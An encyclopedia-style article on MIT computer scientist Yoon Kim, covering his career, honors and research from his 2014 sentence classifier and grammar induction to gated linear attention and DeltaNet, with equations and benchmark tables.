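# Yoon Kim: career, research and public views on AI

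## Career path, MIT research group and honors

Yoon Kim is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on machine learning and natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. He is an associate professor in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS) and runs a research group in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). His best-known early paper, from 2014, presents a small neural network for classifying sentences. He later built models that infer a language's grammar from plain text, and more recently has worked on more efficient replacements for the central component of today's language models. He has also co-written tests of whether those models reason or repeat what they have seen. According to his homepage, his current interests are training and running large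 models efficiently, and understanding the limits of AI systems while making them more capable.

### Language models, attention and transformers

A language model is a system trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Given "The capital of France is", a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". Training goes through billions or trillions of tokens and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. To produce text, the program picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end and predicts again.

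In *The Frontier of Large Language Models with Yoon Kim*, an MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast episode of September 11, 2023, Kim called large language models "just autocomplete systems" at their core, the same in principle as the suggestions in a search box but with a far larger network behind them. He said that over the previous three or four years, researchers had gone from writing separate systems for tasks such as translation and question answering to training one general model on text and adapting it to each task. Kim also argued that the training goal is more demanding than it sounds, because predicting perfectly what a person will say next would take a great deal of knowledge about language and the world.

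To predict well, a model has to connect tokens that stand far apart. In "The keys that she left on the table were gone", the verb "were" agrees with "keys" and not with the nearer noun "table". Attention is the neural network operation that makes such connections: it lets each token draw on others, weighted by computed relevance. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by three learned matrices, which yields a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of all tokens so far, and then mixes their values in proportion to the match. For the token at position *t*, the output is

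$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key lists. The product of query and key is the relevance score, and dividing by the square root of *d* keeps the scores from growing with the size of the lists. The fraction on the right is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sums stop at *t* because a model that is learning to predict the next token must not see it in advance.

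The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the attention-based neural network design behind most current language models. Each of its many layers runs several attention operations in parallel, then passes the result for each token through another small network. The top layer's output becomes the probabilities for the next token. The design is accurate but needs a lot of computation on long texts, because it compares every token with every earlier one. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons per attention operation, and one of 2,000 tokens needs about two million. The abstract of an April 2025 talk, MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL Forum with Prof Yoon Kim* (2025), lists this quadratic growth as one of two reasons for seeking alternatives to the transformer. The other is that transformers cannot solve some kinds of problems even in theory.

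### From finance to a Harvard doctorate

Kim came to AI research late, having started his career in finance. According to his CV, he graduated from Cornell University in 2009 with bachelor's degrees in mathematics and economics, after a summer internship at Merrill Lynch. He worked as an analyst at Morgan Stanley from July 2009 to October 2011 and then at Barclays Capital until July 2012. That year he also completed a master's degree in statistics at Columbia University. He then worked as a data scientist at the insurer American International Group (AIG) until August 2016. While there, he took a second master's degree, in data science, at New York University (NYU), where David Sontag was his advisor. He received a full merit scholarship from NYU in 2013 and graduated in 2015. He had no gap in employment between 2009 and 2016, so he must have done both master's degrees while working.

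Kara Miller, the podcast's host, says Kim did not do very well in the one computer science course he took in college. In graduate school he took a course in machine learning and later one in natural language processing, though he did not name the school. He told MIT CSAIL Alliances that the subject fascinated him and that he could see himself "being in this field for the rest of my life". He therefore returned to graduate school to prepare for a research career, but had not yet decided between a university and a company. His first papers on language date from 2014, midway through his NYU degree, and include the sentence classifier paper, which he wrote alone.

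Kim did his doctorate at Harvard University under Alexander Rush. He co-authored a 2016 paper with both Sontag and Rush on language models that read words letter by letter, so his NYU and Harvard work overlapped. He spent summers as a research intern at Facebook in 2017, DeepMind in 2018 and Google in 2019. He received his PhD in 2020 for a dissertation titled *Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (a latent variable is a quantity that is included in a model but never observed). Between January and April 2020 he gave talks at eight North American institutions, including Columbia, Carnegie Mellon, Toronto and MIT, a pattern typical of an academic job search.

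### From the MIT-IBM lab to the faculty

In the year before July 2021, just before he became a professor, Kim held a research job with IBM ties, but three sources differ on its title and start date. Kim's CV lists him as a research scientist at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, a joint venture of MIT and IBM, from June 2019 to July 2021. That start date falls before his doctorate and overlaps with his Google internship. MIT EECS's *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments* says that between finishing his doctorate and 2021 he was a postdoc at IBM and a visiting scientist at CSAIL. MIT EECS's *MIT faculty, alumni named 2026 Sloan Research Fellows* (2026) says he spent one year as a postdoc at the lab. The CV is the better evidence on both points, since it is Kim's own and dates each job to the month. The department may be using "postdoc" loosely for the stage between a degree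 and a faculty post.

In April 2026, MIT and IBM launched a successor to the lab that added quantum computing to its scope, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* (2026). Kim has a profile on the new lab's website.

MIT appointed Kim assistant professor in July 2021 and promoted him to associate professor without tenure on July 1, 2025. At MIT, becoming an associate professor does not by itself bring a permanent post. His homepage gave his title as "associate professor" in June 2026, without mentioning tenure. MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions* does not include Kim among the four people who became associate professors with tenure on July 1, 2026, so his rank is still associate professor without tenure.

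He also holds a named chair, which MIT EECS announced in *Five in EECS Appointed to Career Development Professorships*, appointing him NBX Career Development Assistant Professor retroactive to July 1, 2021. Career development chairs support faculty early in their careers. Since his promotion, some MIT pages have listed him as "NBX Career Development Professor" and others, including the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's profile, *Yoon Kim*, as "NBX Professor".

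### Research group and teaching

In June 2026 the group had eight members. According to MIT's *Prof Yoon Kim*, Kim supervises postdoctoral researcher Hadeel Al-Negheimish under the IBK fellowship, an MIT program that places fellows with faculty members. Zhaofeng Wu, who reports being a PhD student of Kim's, was first author of a 2025 paper arguing that language models represent meaning in a shared way across languages. Kim advises Han Guo jointly with the computer scientist Eric Xing, and Isha Puri jointly with Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT professor who works on machine learning for health. The other four members are Lucas Torroba Hennigen, Abbas Zeitoun, Linlu Qiu and Oliver Sieberling.

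Bailin Wang, Ani Nrusimha, Songlin Yang and Tiwa Eisape have left Kim's group. Kim advised Eisape jointly with Roger Levy, who studies how people process language. Yang started a PhD under Kim in 2023 (Yang, 2024), after a master's degree at ShanghaiTech University. The departures of Yang and Wang matter a lot for so small a group. Each co-wrote four of the nine recent papers that Kim selected for his homepage, and six of the nine have at least one of them as an author. All four of Yang's papers are about making attention more efficient or more capable.

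Kim's collaborators outside the group changed as he moved. Rush co-authored most of his papers up to 2020, often with Sam Wiseman. Sontag worked with him again in 2024, on a paper about several language models writing a text together. Yikang Shen and Rameswar Panda often work with him on attention, and Tri Dao, who designs fast attention software, co-authored two papers with him in 2025. Jacob Andreas, a department colleague and one of the four who received tenure in 2026, has written with Kim about how models learn from examples in their input.

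Kim has also taught with Andreas, on 6.8611, Quantitative Methods in Natural Language Processing, and he developed a course on large language models, 6.S986. Before coming to MIT, he was a teaching fellow for a data science course at Harvard in 2016 and co-instructor of a graduate course there on machine learning for language in 2018. Also in 2018, he gave a conference tutorial with Wiseman and Rush on the subject of his dissertation. At MIT, he has served on committees for graduate admissions in his research area and for a faculty search.

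### Honors and grants

Kim's first prize was for work that had little to do with language. In 2014, while at AIG and NYU, Kim won the KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest. That year's data came from DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers ask the public to pay for classroom projects, and entrants had to predict which requests would be especially "exciting" by the site's criteria. The winning code is public in *kdd_2014*, posted under the username yoonkim. It averages the predictions of two models and multiplies the result by a discount factor. The instructions also list government data on the type of each school as a required input.

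During his doctorate, Kim co-authored OpenNMT, free software for machine translation, which was runner-up for best demonstration paper at the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Google gave him a PhD fellowship in 2018, and Harvard gave him its award for an outstanding computer science dissertation in 2020.

Since then, most of his recognition has come with funding for one line of work, more efficient language models. In 2024 he became an AI2050 Early Career Fellow. According to MIT EECS's *Beery, Farina, Ghassemi, Kim named AI2050 Early Career Fellows*, AI2050 is a program of Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, that asks fellows to imagine that AI has turned out hugely beneficial by 2050 and to work on the problems that had to be solved along the way. Schmidt Sciences' *Yoon Kim* lists his project under "Capabilities" and describes its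 goal as designing new models that need less computing power, so that they can handle long texts or run on a user's own device.

The promotion and the start of Kim's CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for early-career faculty, both fell on July 1, 2025. NSF's *CAREER* entry for Kim lists an amount of $600,000 and an end date of June 30, 2030. The grant covers efficient model designs, training methods and ways of storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. Also on July 1, Google announced the ML and Systems Junior Faculty Award, a new prize for assistant professors. Vahdat (2025), in *A new award from Google for ML and systems pioneers in academia*, reported more than 50 winners at 27 American universities, each receiving $100,000 in unrestricted funding. MIT EECS's *2024-25 EECS Faculty Award Roundup* lists Kim as a recipient of the Google award.

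Kim's latest honor is a 2026 Sloan Research Fellowship, which the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gives to early-career researchers in the United States and Canada for their work as a whole. The fellowship pays $75,000 over two years. Kim was one of 126 recipients, eight of them on the MIT faculty.

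## Neural models of words and sentence structure, 2014 to 2021

Between 2014 and 2021, Kim's research moved from classifying sentences to inferring their grammar. Large pretrained transformers are now used for nearly all the tasks in his papers from this period, so most of the models are of historical interest. One method, sequence-level distillation, remains standard in machine translation.

### The 2014 sentence classifier

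A sentence classifier labels sentences, for example by marking a line from a film review as "positive" or "negative". In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014), Kim did this with a convolutional neural network, a design from computer vision that slides small pattern detectors over its input.

The network first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of 300 numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Kim took the vectors from word2vec, a public collection that Google researchers had trained on 100 billion words of news.

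Filters then slide along the sentence. A filter scores every window of *h* neighboring words:

$$c_i = f(w \cdot x_{i:i+h-1} + b)$$

Here *x* stands for the vectors of the words in the window, joined end to end. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and *f* turns negative results into zero. In "the film was not good", a filter three words wide has three windows: "the film was", "film was not" and "was not good". A filter that responds to negated praise might score them 0, 0.2 and 2.3.

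Max-pooling keeps only the highest score from each filter, here 2.3, so neither the position of the telling phrase nor the length of the sentence matters. Kim used 100 filters for each of three widths (three, four and five words), which reduces any sentence to 300 numbers. A final softmax layer turns these into a probability for each label.

Kim compared four versions on seven tasks. One started from random word vectors, one kept the word2vec vectors fixed, one adjusted them during training, and one used a fixed and an adjustable copy side by side. The scores are percentages of correct labels:

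| Task | Random | Fixed | Adjusted | Both copies | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 76.1 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Stanford film reviews, five grades | 45.0 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 47.4 | 48.7 |
| Stanford film reviews, two grades | 82.7 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 88.1 | 87.8 |
| Subjective or objective | 89.6 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| Type of question | 91.2 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 92.2 | 95.0 |
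| Product reviews | 79.8 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 85.0 | 82.7 |
| Polarity of opinions | 83.4 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 87.2 |

The network beat the earlier methods on four of the seven tasks. Some of those methods needed parse trees, and the one that did best on question types used 60 hand-coded rules. Most of the gain came from the pretrained vectors, and its size surprised Kim. Adjusting the vectors during training also helped. In word2vec, the nearest neighbor of "bad" is "good" because the two words appear in similar contexts. After training on film reviews, the nearest neighbor was "terrible".

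Researchers stopped using the filters for most language tasks but kept pretraining. From 2018 they pretrained whole networks, rather than only the word vectors, on plain text, then adapted them to each task in much the same way.

### Letters, distillation and translation software

A model that stores one vector per word has no built-in link between related words such as "eventful" and "uneventful". In *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (2015, presented at a conference in 2016), Kim, Jernite and colleagues ran the same kind of filters over the letters of each word and built the word's vector from the results. The vectors went into a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads one word at a time and was the usual language model before the transformer.

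The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. A perplexity of 79 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 79 equally likely words. On a standard English test, the letter-based model reached 78.9 with 19 million parameters (learned numbers), while the best comparable model had 78.4 with 52 million. The gains were larger in languages whose words take many forms, such as Czech, where perplexity fell from 493 with whole words to 371 with letters. Today's models mostly use tokens that are a compromise between whole words and letters.

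Size was also the problem in Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". In translation, the existing method had the student match the teacher's probabilities one word at a time. Kim and Rush wanted it to match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences, which means minimizing

$$-\sum_{t} q(t \mid s)\, \log p(t \mid s)$$

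where *s* is the source sentence, *q* the teacher's distribution and *p* the student's. The sum runs over every possible translation *t*, far too many to list. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single term, the translation that the teacher prefers. This gives a simple recipe: train a teacher, have it translate the whole training set, and train the student on those translations in place of the human ones.

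In English-to-German translation, a student model trained on human translations scored 14.7 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, when it picked the most likely word at each step. When trained on the teacher's output, it scored 18.9. The teacher scored 19.5, but it needed a slower search that tracks five candidate translations at once, so the student was ten times faster. After Kim and Rush removed 80% of the weights of their best student, it had 13 times fewer parameters than the teacher and scored 0.4 BLEU lower.

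Their explanation was that modeling every acceptable translation wastes a small network's capacity. The distilled student put 16.9% of its probability on its top translation, compared with 0.9% for the ordinary student. The distilled student translated better, even though its perplexity on human translations was much worse, at 22.7 compared with 8.2.

The method spread quickly. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) reports that almost all systems that produce the words of a translation in parallel depended on it. The survey *KD4MT* (2026), published ten years after the original paper, still lists word-level and sequence-level distillation as the two main approaches of their type in translation. Distillation itself requires computing, which offsets some of the savings. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) points out that generating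 the teacher's translations can take up most of that computing. Developers of large language models use the same method when they train a small model on text written by a bigger one.

The code that Kim and Rush released grew into the OpenNMT toolkit, which Harvard developed with the translation company SYSTRAN. Klein, Kim and colleagues (2017) reported in *OpenNMT* that the toolkit scored 19.34 BLEU from English to German, against 18.25 for the rival toolkit Nematus, and trained about 60% faster. OpenNMT had roughly 4,000 lines of code, while Moses, the standard toolkit of the previous generation, had over 100,000. OpenNMT was still active in two versions at the end of 2020, according to the review *Neural Machine Translation* (2020).

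### Latent variables and the sum over parses

None of these models represents sentence structure explicitly. Kim's other line of work represented it with latent variable models, in which the unobserved variable can be a sentence's parse tree. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) presents them as a way to build prior knowledge and structural relationships into a model.

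"She saw the man with the telescope" has two parses. In one, she looks through the telescope; in the other, the man is carrying it. Suppose a model gives the sentence together with the first parse a joint probability of 0.006, and the sentence together with the second 0.002. The probability of the sentence *x* is the sum over parses *z*, and the posterior probability of the first parse, its probability once the sentence is known, is its share of that sum:

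$$p(x) = \sum_z p(x, z) = 0.006 + 0.002 = 0.008, \qquad p(z_1 \mid x) = \frac{0.006}{0.008} = 0.75$$

Training raises *p(x)* for the sentences in the data and does not require labels for the correct parses. Each parse influences the update in proportion to its posterior probability, so the first parse here gets three quarters of the weight.

The sum is easy to compute with two parses. But if every phrase splits into two parts, a 10-word sentence has 4,862 possible trees and a 20-word sentence has more than 1.7 billion. A latent variable model of syntax is practical only with a shortcut for computing the sum or a good approximation to it.

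### Structured attention

In *Structured Attention Networks* (2017), Kim, Denton and colleagues observed that ordinary attention already fits this scheme. The latent variable is the token to look at, the softmax gives its probabilities, and the output is the average of the token vectors weighted by those probabilities. This average is easy to compute because there are only as many possibilities as tokens. They proposed keeping the averaging but letting the latent variable be a whole structure.

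One version uses trees in which every word except the top one has a single parent word. In the telescope sentence, the parent of "with" is "saw" in the first parse and "man" in the second. If the layer gives the parses weights of 0.75 and 0.25, its output for "with" is 0.75 times the vector of "saw" plus 0.25 times the vector of "man". In general, the weight of a link between a word and its parent is the total probability of all trees that contain it. Dynamic programming, which stores partial sums and reuses them, finds these weights in time proportional to the cube of the sentence length. Each step is differentiable, so the network can learn to parse by training on its final task, without annotated trees. Another version selects runs of neighboring tokens instead of parents.

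The clearest gain came on an artificial task, rewriting arithmetic formulas from one notation into another. With brackets nested four deep, the tree version got 64.5% of the output right before its first mistake, while simple attention got 23.3%. At six levels, deeper than anything in training, both did badly, with the tree version at 18.2% and simple attention at 8.5%.

On real language, the benefit depended on whether the model still had structure to find. Written Japanese has no spaces, and in translation from raw Japanese characters to English, attention over runs of characters raised BLEU from 12.6 to 14.6. When a separate program had already divided the text into words, the gain was only 0.2, which Kim and colleagues thought unlikely to be statistically significant. Tree attention scored 86.8% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with a baseline of 86.2%.

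The method required considerable computation, and Klein and colleagues called it "quite computationally complex" even as they offered it as an option in OpenNMT. The transformer, introduced the same year, kept ordinary attention and became the dominant design.

### Compound grammars

Structured attention uses trees to help with another task. The goal of grammar induction is to find the trees themselves, by learning a language's phrase structure from sentences without annotated parse trees.

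A context-free grammar is a set of rewrite rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase". A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) gives each rule a probability, and the probabilities of all rules for the same symbol add up to 1. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules, so a tree built from three rules with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.04 has a probability of 0.006. Researchers had known since the early 1990s that fitting such a grammar directly to plain text rarely produces sensible phrases.

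In *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction*, Kim, Dyer and Rush (2019) used a neural network to compute rule probabilities from vectors for the grammar's symbols, so that training on one rule also adjusts the probabilities of related rules. This "neural PCFG" makes the same assumptions as a traditional probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) but is much easier to train.

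Their other change, the "compound" part, gave each sentence its own rule probabilities. In an ordinary PCFG, the choice of verb doesn't affect the choice of object, although in real sentences "watched" makes an object like "movie" more likely. The compound grammar draws a vector *z* of 64 random numbers for each sentence and feeds it to the network that computes the rule probabilities. All parts of the tree share the vector, so it can coordinate them. The vector seemed to capture topic, since sentences about military contracts, for example, had similar vectors. *The Return of Lexical Dependencies* (2020) built on this model and added links between individual words.

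Once *z* is fixed, what remains is an ordinary PCFG, and for that there is a shortcut, the inside algorithm. It computes β(*i*, *j*, *A*), the total probability of all the ways in which symbol *A* can produce words *i* to *j*, from the values for shorter stretches:

$$\beta(i,j,A) = \sum_{B,C} \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} \pi_z(A \to B\,C)\; \beta(i,k,B)\; \beta(k+1,j,C)$$

Here π_z is the probability of a rule given *z*, and *k* is the point where the stretch divides in two. This method works because the inside of a phrase does not depend on the words around it. A sentence of 20 words has only 210 stretches, so the program fills in a small table instead of listing more than a billion possible trees.

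The vector itself has no such shortcut, since the exact probability of a sentence is an integral over all possible values of *z*. Kim and colleagues used variational inference, which replaces a posterior that is too hard to compute with a simpler distribution and makes that as accurate as possible. A second network reads the sentence and outputs a bell-shaped distribution *q* over the values of *z* that probably produced it. The program samples a *z* from *q*, sums over all trees exactly with the inside algorithm, and raises the right-hand side of

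$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

The first term rewards vectors that make the sentence likely. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as *q* moves away from *p(z)*, the distribution from which the model draws its vectors. The gap between the two sides shrinks as *q* gets closer to the true posterior.

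To test the grammars, Kim and colleagues compared their phrases with those that linguists had marked in newspaper text. F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the model found. These are averages over four runs, except for the fixed right-branching rule and the ceiling:

| Method | English F1 | Chinese F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 19.2 | 15.7 |
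| Always branch to the right | 39.5 | 20.0 |
| PRPN (neural language model) | 47.3 | 30.4 |
| Ordered Neurons (neural language model) | 48.1 | 25.4 |
| Neural PCFG | 50.8 | 25.7 |
| Compound PCFG | 55.2 | 36.0 |
| Best possible with two-way branching | 84.3 | 81.1 |

A traditional PCFG scored below 35 in English, worse than always branching to the right. The compound grammar did best of the tested methods in both languages, but was still far below the highest achievable score. Kim and colleagues admitted that they had used annotated trees to choose settings such as grammar size, which helped the English result a little.

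The grammar was a poor language model, with a perplexity of 196.3 against 86.2 for an LSTM. But Kim and colleagues used its trees to train a more flexible network that generates a sentence and its tree together. After further training on plain text, this network reached a perplexity of 83.7. Given pairs such as "the senators near the assistant are old" and the same sentence with "is", it gave the grammatical one a higher probability 76.1% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the LSTM. A network first trained on the linguists' trees also scored 76.1%.

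### The dissertation and latent neural grammars

In *Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, Kim (2020) makes the general case for combining latent variable models with deep networks. Latent variable models have explicit assumptions and can reveal structure in data. Deep networks predict better, but whatever they have learned about language stays implicit in their hidden layers. Kim proposes keeping the explicit structure and using neural networks to compute the probabilities within it.

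Flexible networks usually make it impossible to compute the exact sum over latent variables, so much of the dissertation is about variational inference. Its main technical finding is that standard variational inference is often not good enough for language. In models of whole sentences, for instance, training often ends in "posterior collapse", where the network makes no use of the latent variable. To address this, Kim started with the inference network's estimate and refined it separately for each sentence. Other chapters develop remedies for attention, parse trees and grammars.

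Kim's single-author paper *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Latent Neural Grammars* (2021) extended the approach to tasks that turn one sequence into another, such as translation. The model infers a latent tree for the input and builds a latent tree for the output, linking each node of the output tree to a node of the input tree. No efficient method sums over all possible pairs of trees, so training samples an input tree and sums exactly over the output trees. Even so, the computation grows with the cube of each sequence's length, and doubling both lengths multiplies it by 64.

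The main test was SCAN, a set of simple English commands that a model has to translate into actions: "jump twice after walk" becomes WALK JUMP JUMP. A grammar can treat "jump twice" as a unit, and what it learns from "walk twice" carries over. SCAN checks for exactly this by holding back certain combinations. In the "jump" test, training shows "jump" only on its own. In the "around right" test, that phrase never occurs in training, and in the "length" test the correct answers are longer than any in training. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

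| Model | Jump | Around right | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| T5-base (pretrained transformer) | 99.5 | 33.2 | 14.4 |
| Latent neural grammar | 96.8 | 98.7 | 95.7 |

Kim wanted to see whether the grammar could perform respectably on these tests while learning structures that a person can read. Kim did not present it as the best system, and several other specialized methods scored 100.

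### Is built-in structure necessary?

Today's general-purpose language models write grammatical text in many languages without being given a grammar, which is an obvious objection to building structure into models. Kim anticipated this objection. In 2017, Kim and colleagues granted that a deep model might learn structure implicitly with enough data. In 2021, Kim gave the theoretical reason, which is that a model that predicts one word at a time can in principle represent any distribution over sentences, so a large enough model with enough data should get close to the right one.

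Kim's reply in 2021 was that standard models need many examples and can rely on surface patterns that fail when familiar parts appear in a new arrangement. The SCAN results support this only in part, since pretraining alone was enough to solve the "jump" test, though not the other two. T5-base is also tiny by current standards, so its failures are weak evidence about the models of 2026. And SCAN's commands come from a small artificial grammar, which suits a grammar-based model far better than ordinary language does.

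The case for explicit structure is stronger when data are scarce or when the goal is to explain the structure itself. Kim wrote in the dissertation that grammars learned from text could offer insight into how people acquire language, which fluent output alone is not enough to explain.

Combining the two approaches was difficult. In early experiments for the 2021 paper, Kim used a grammar that could pass parts of a sentence to an ordinary neural language model. After a little training, the system used only the language model, so Kim dropped the idea.

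## Faster and more expressive forms of attention

Kim's 2017 structured attention required more computation than standard attention. In later work with Songlin Yang, Bailin Wang and others, Kim has mostly tried to make attention more efficient. The computation in standard attention grows quadratically with the length of the text. Standard attention also needs a lot of memory, because a model generating text has to store a key and a value for every token so far.

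Another weakness is in position encoding, which is how a transformer represents the order of its tokens. Common encodings depend only on the distance between two tokens and ignore the content between them. This hampers state tracking, or following something that changes through a text, such as the value of a variable in code.

### Linear attention as a memory

Linear attention, which other researchers introduced in 2020, drops the softmax and weights each value directly by the match between query and key. The sum can then be regrouped:

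$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q_t = S_t\, q_t$$

The part in brackets does not involve the query. The model can therefore keep it as a single matrix *S* and update it once per token:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

*S* works as a fixed-size memory, and the total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. If each query, key and value has 64 numbers, *S* has 4,096, as many as the keys and values of 32 tokens combined.

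The drawback is that this memory never erases anything. Suppose a program sets a variable to 5 and later to 7, and the model writes both values under the same key *k*, a vector of length 1. After the first write, a query equal to *k* returns 5. After the second, it returns their sum, 12, instead of 7. Different keys can interfere too. At most 64 keys of 64 numbers each can be perpendicular to each other, so in a longer text the keys overlap and their values mix.

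### Gated linear attention

One remedy is to let old content fade. RetNet, an earlier model from another group, multiplies the memory by a constant slightly below 1 at every step. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, made the decay depend on the text:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^\top$$

The model computes α, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, from the current token. Each number sets the decay for one dimension of the keys, so the model can keep some content while it forgets the rest. With a decay of 0.9 in every dimension, the model retrieves 0.9 × 5 + 7 = 11.5 for the variable in the example, which is a little better than 12 but still wrong.

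The paper, whose last author is Kim, also made linear attention fast in practice. Updating *S* one token at a time needs little arithmetic but leaves most of a graphics processor (GPU) idle, because GPUs are built for large matrix multiplications. Yang and colleagues split the text into chunks, compare all pairs of tokens within each chunk, and pass only *S* from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 16,384 tokens needs about half a million pairwise comparisons instead of 134 million, plus 256 updates of *S*. Their software also limits how much data moves between the GPU's small, fast memory and its large, slow memory. It ran faster than FlashAttention-2, a highly optimized program for standard attention, even on texts as short as about 1,000 tokens.

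A gated linear attention (GLA) model trained on 2,000-token passages still worked at 18,000 tokens on one test set, while standard transformers failed beyond their training length.

### The delta rule

Decay weakens old content whether or not it conflicts with the new. The delta rule replaces only what is stored under the current key. The model first reads the old value, $S_{t-1}k_t$, and then writes a fraction β of the difference between the new value and the old one:

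$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top = S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

In the example, β = 1 gives 5 + (7 − 5) = 7, the correct value. With β = 0.5, the memory moves halfway and returns 6. Values stored under keys perpendicular to *k* don't change. The model computes β from each token, so it can learn when to overwrite the memory and when to keep it.

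The delta rule dates from 1960. Imanol Schlag and colleagues built it into linear attention in 2021 and called the result DeltaNet. Their training method processed text one token at a time, which made large models impractical. Processing tokens in parallel is difficult because what the model writes to memory at each token depends on what it reads from memory, which depends on every earlier write. Plain linear attention doesn't have this dependence because all its values are known in advance.

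Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, again with Kim as last author, solved this by rewriting the memory as a plain sum, $S_t = \sum_i u_i k_i^\top$. The vectors *u* are corrected values:

$$u_t = \beta_t\Big(v_t - \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} u_i\,(k_i^\top k_t)\Big)$$

In the example with β = 1, the corrected values are 5 and 2, and adding them now gives 7. Once the program has every *u*, it can proceed as in ordinary linear attention. It never has to store a full matrix for every token, because each *u* is only a vector.

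Each *u* still depends on the earlier ones, but within a chunk these equations form a triangular system, in which the first equation has one unknown, the second adds another, and so on. The program solves this small system for each chunk and does nearly everything else as matrix multiplication. The effects of earlier chunks enter through *S*. The method adapts a 1985 result about products of Householder matrices, which describe reflections and have almost the same form as $I - \beta kk^\top$.

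### Where standard attention still won

Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and compared them with a modern transformer, RetNet, GLA and Mamba, another design with a fixed-size memory. "Average" is accuracy on six tests, mostly of common-sense reasoning. SWDE and FDA test fact extraction from web pages and PDF documents, and SQuAD tests reading comprehension. "Filters" are short convolutions over neighboring tokens, which Mamba and DeltaNet also have.

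| Model | Perplexity | Average | SWDE | SQuAD | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.85 | 50.9 | 66.6 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| RetNet | 18.64 | 48.9 | 42.8 | 34.7 | 14.3 |
| Mamba | 17.06 | 50.0 | 41.4 | 35.2 | 6.2 |
| GLA | 17.22 | 51.0 | 50.6 | 42.6 | 19.9 |
| GLA with filters | 17.25 | 50.4 | 52.4 | 37.4 | 22.3 |
| DeltaNet | 16.87 | 51.6 | 49.5 | 37.4 | 17.2 |
| DeltaNet, half its layers sliding-window attention | 16.56 | 52.1 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 22.3 |
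| DeltaNet, two layers of standard attention | 16.55 | 51.8 | 71.0 | 43.0 | 29.8 |

DeltaNet matched the transformer in perplexity and slightly beat it on the average. The transformer was much better at extracting facts, which requires exact recall of details anywhere in a document. DeltaNet also did worse than GLA with filters on both extraction tasks, although the delta rule is meant to improve recall, probably because its memory was half as large. At 340 million parameters, where both had equal memory, DeltaNet did better on all three recall tasks.

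The results were less favorable in a larger run, where a 3-billion-parameter DeltaNet trained on a trillion tokens averaged 59.8% on six benchmarks, against 62.3% for a transformer trained with the same settings. DeltaNet also trained more slowly than GLA and did worse on texts longer than those used in training. Yang and colleagues suspected that DeltaNet needed a decay factor.

### Gated DeltaNet and other follow-ups

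Yang added that factor in *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), written with Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh and without Kim. The update multiplies the old memory by a number α between 0 and 1 before it writes:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The delta rule corrects a single entry, while α lets the model clear its whole memory quickly, for instance when the subject changes. The paper extended the parallel algorithm from Kim's group to train this version.

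Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaces the single α with a separate decay for each dimension of the keys, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains. GLA has the same kind of decay, so Kimi Delta Attention in effect combines the main ideas of the two papers by Kim's group. Yang is one of its many authors.

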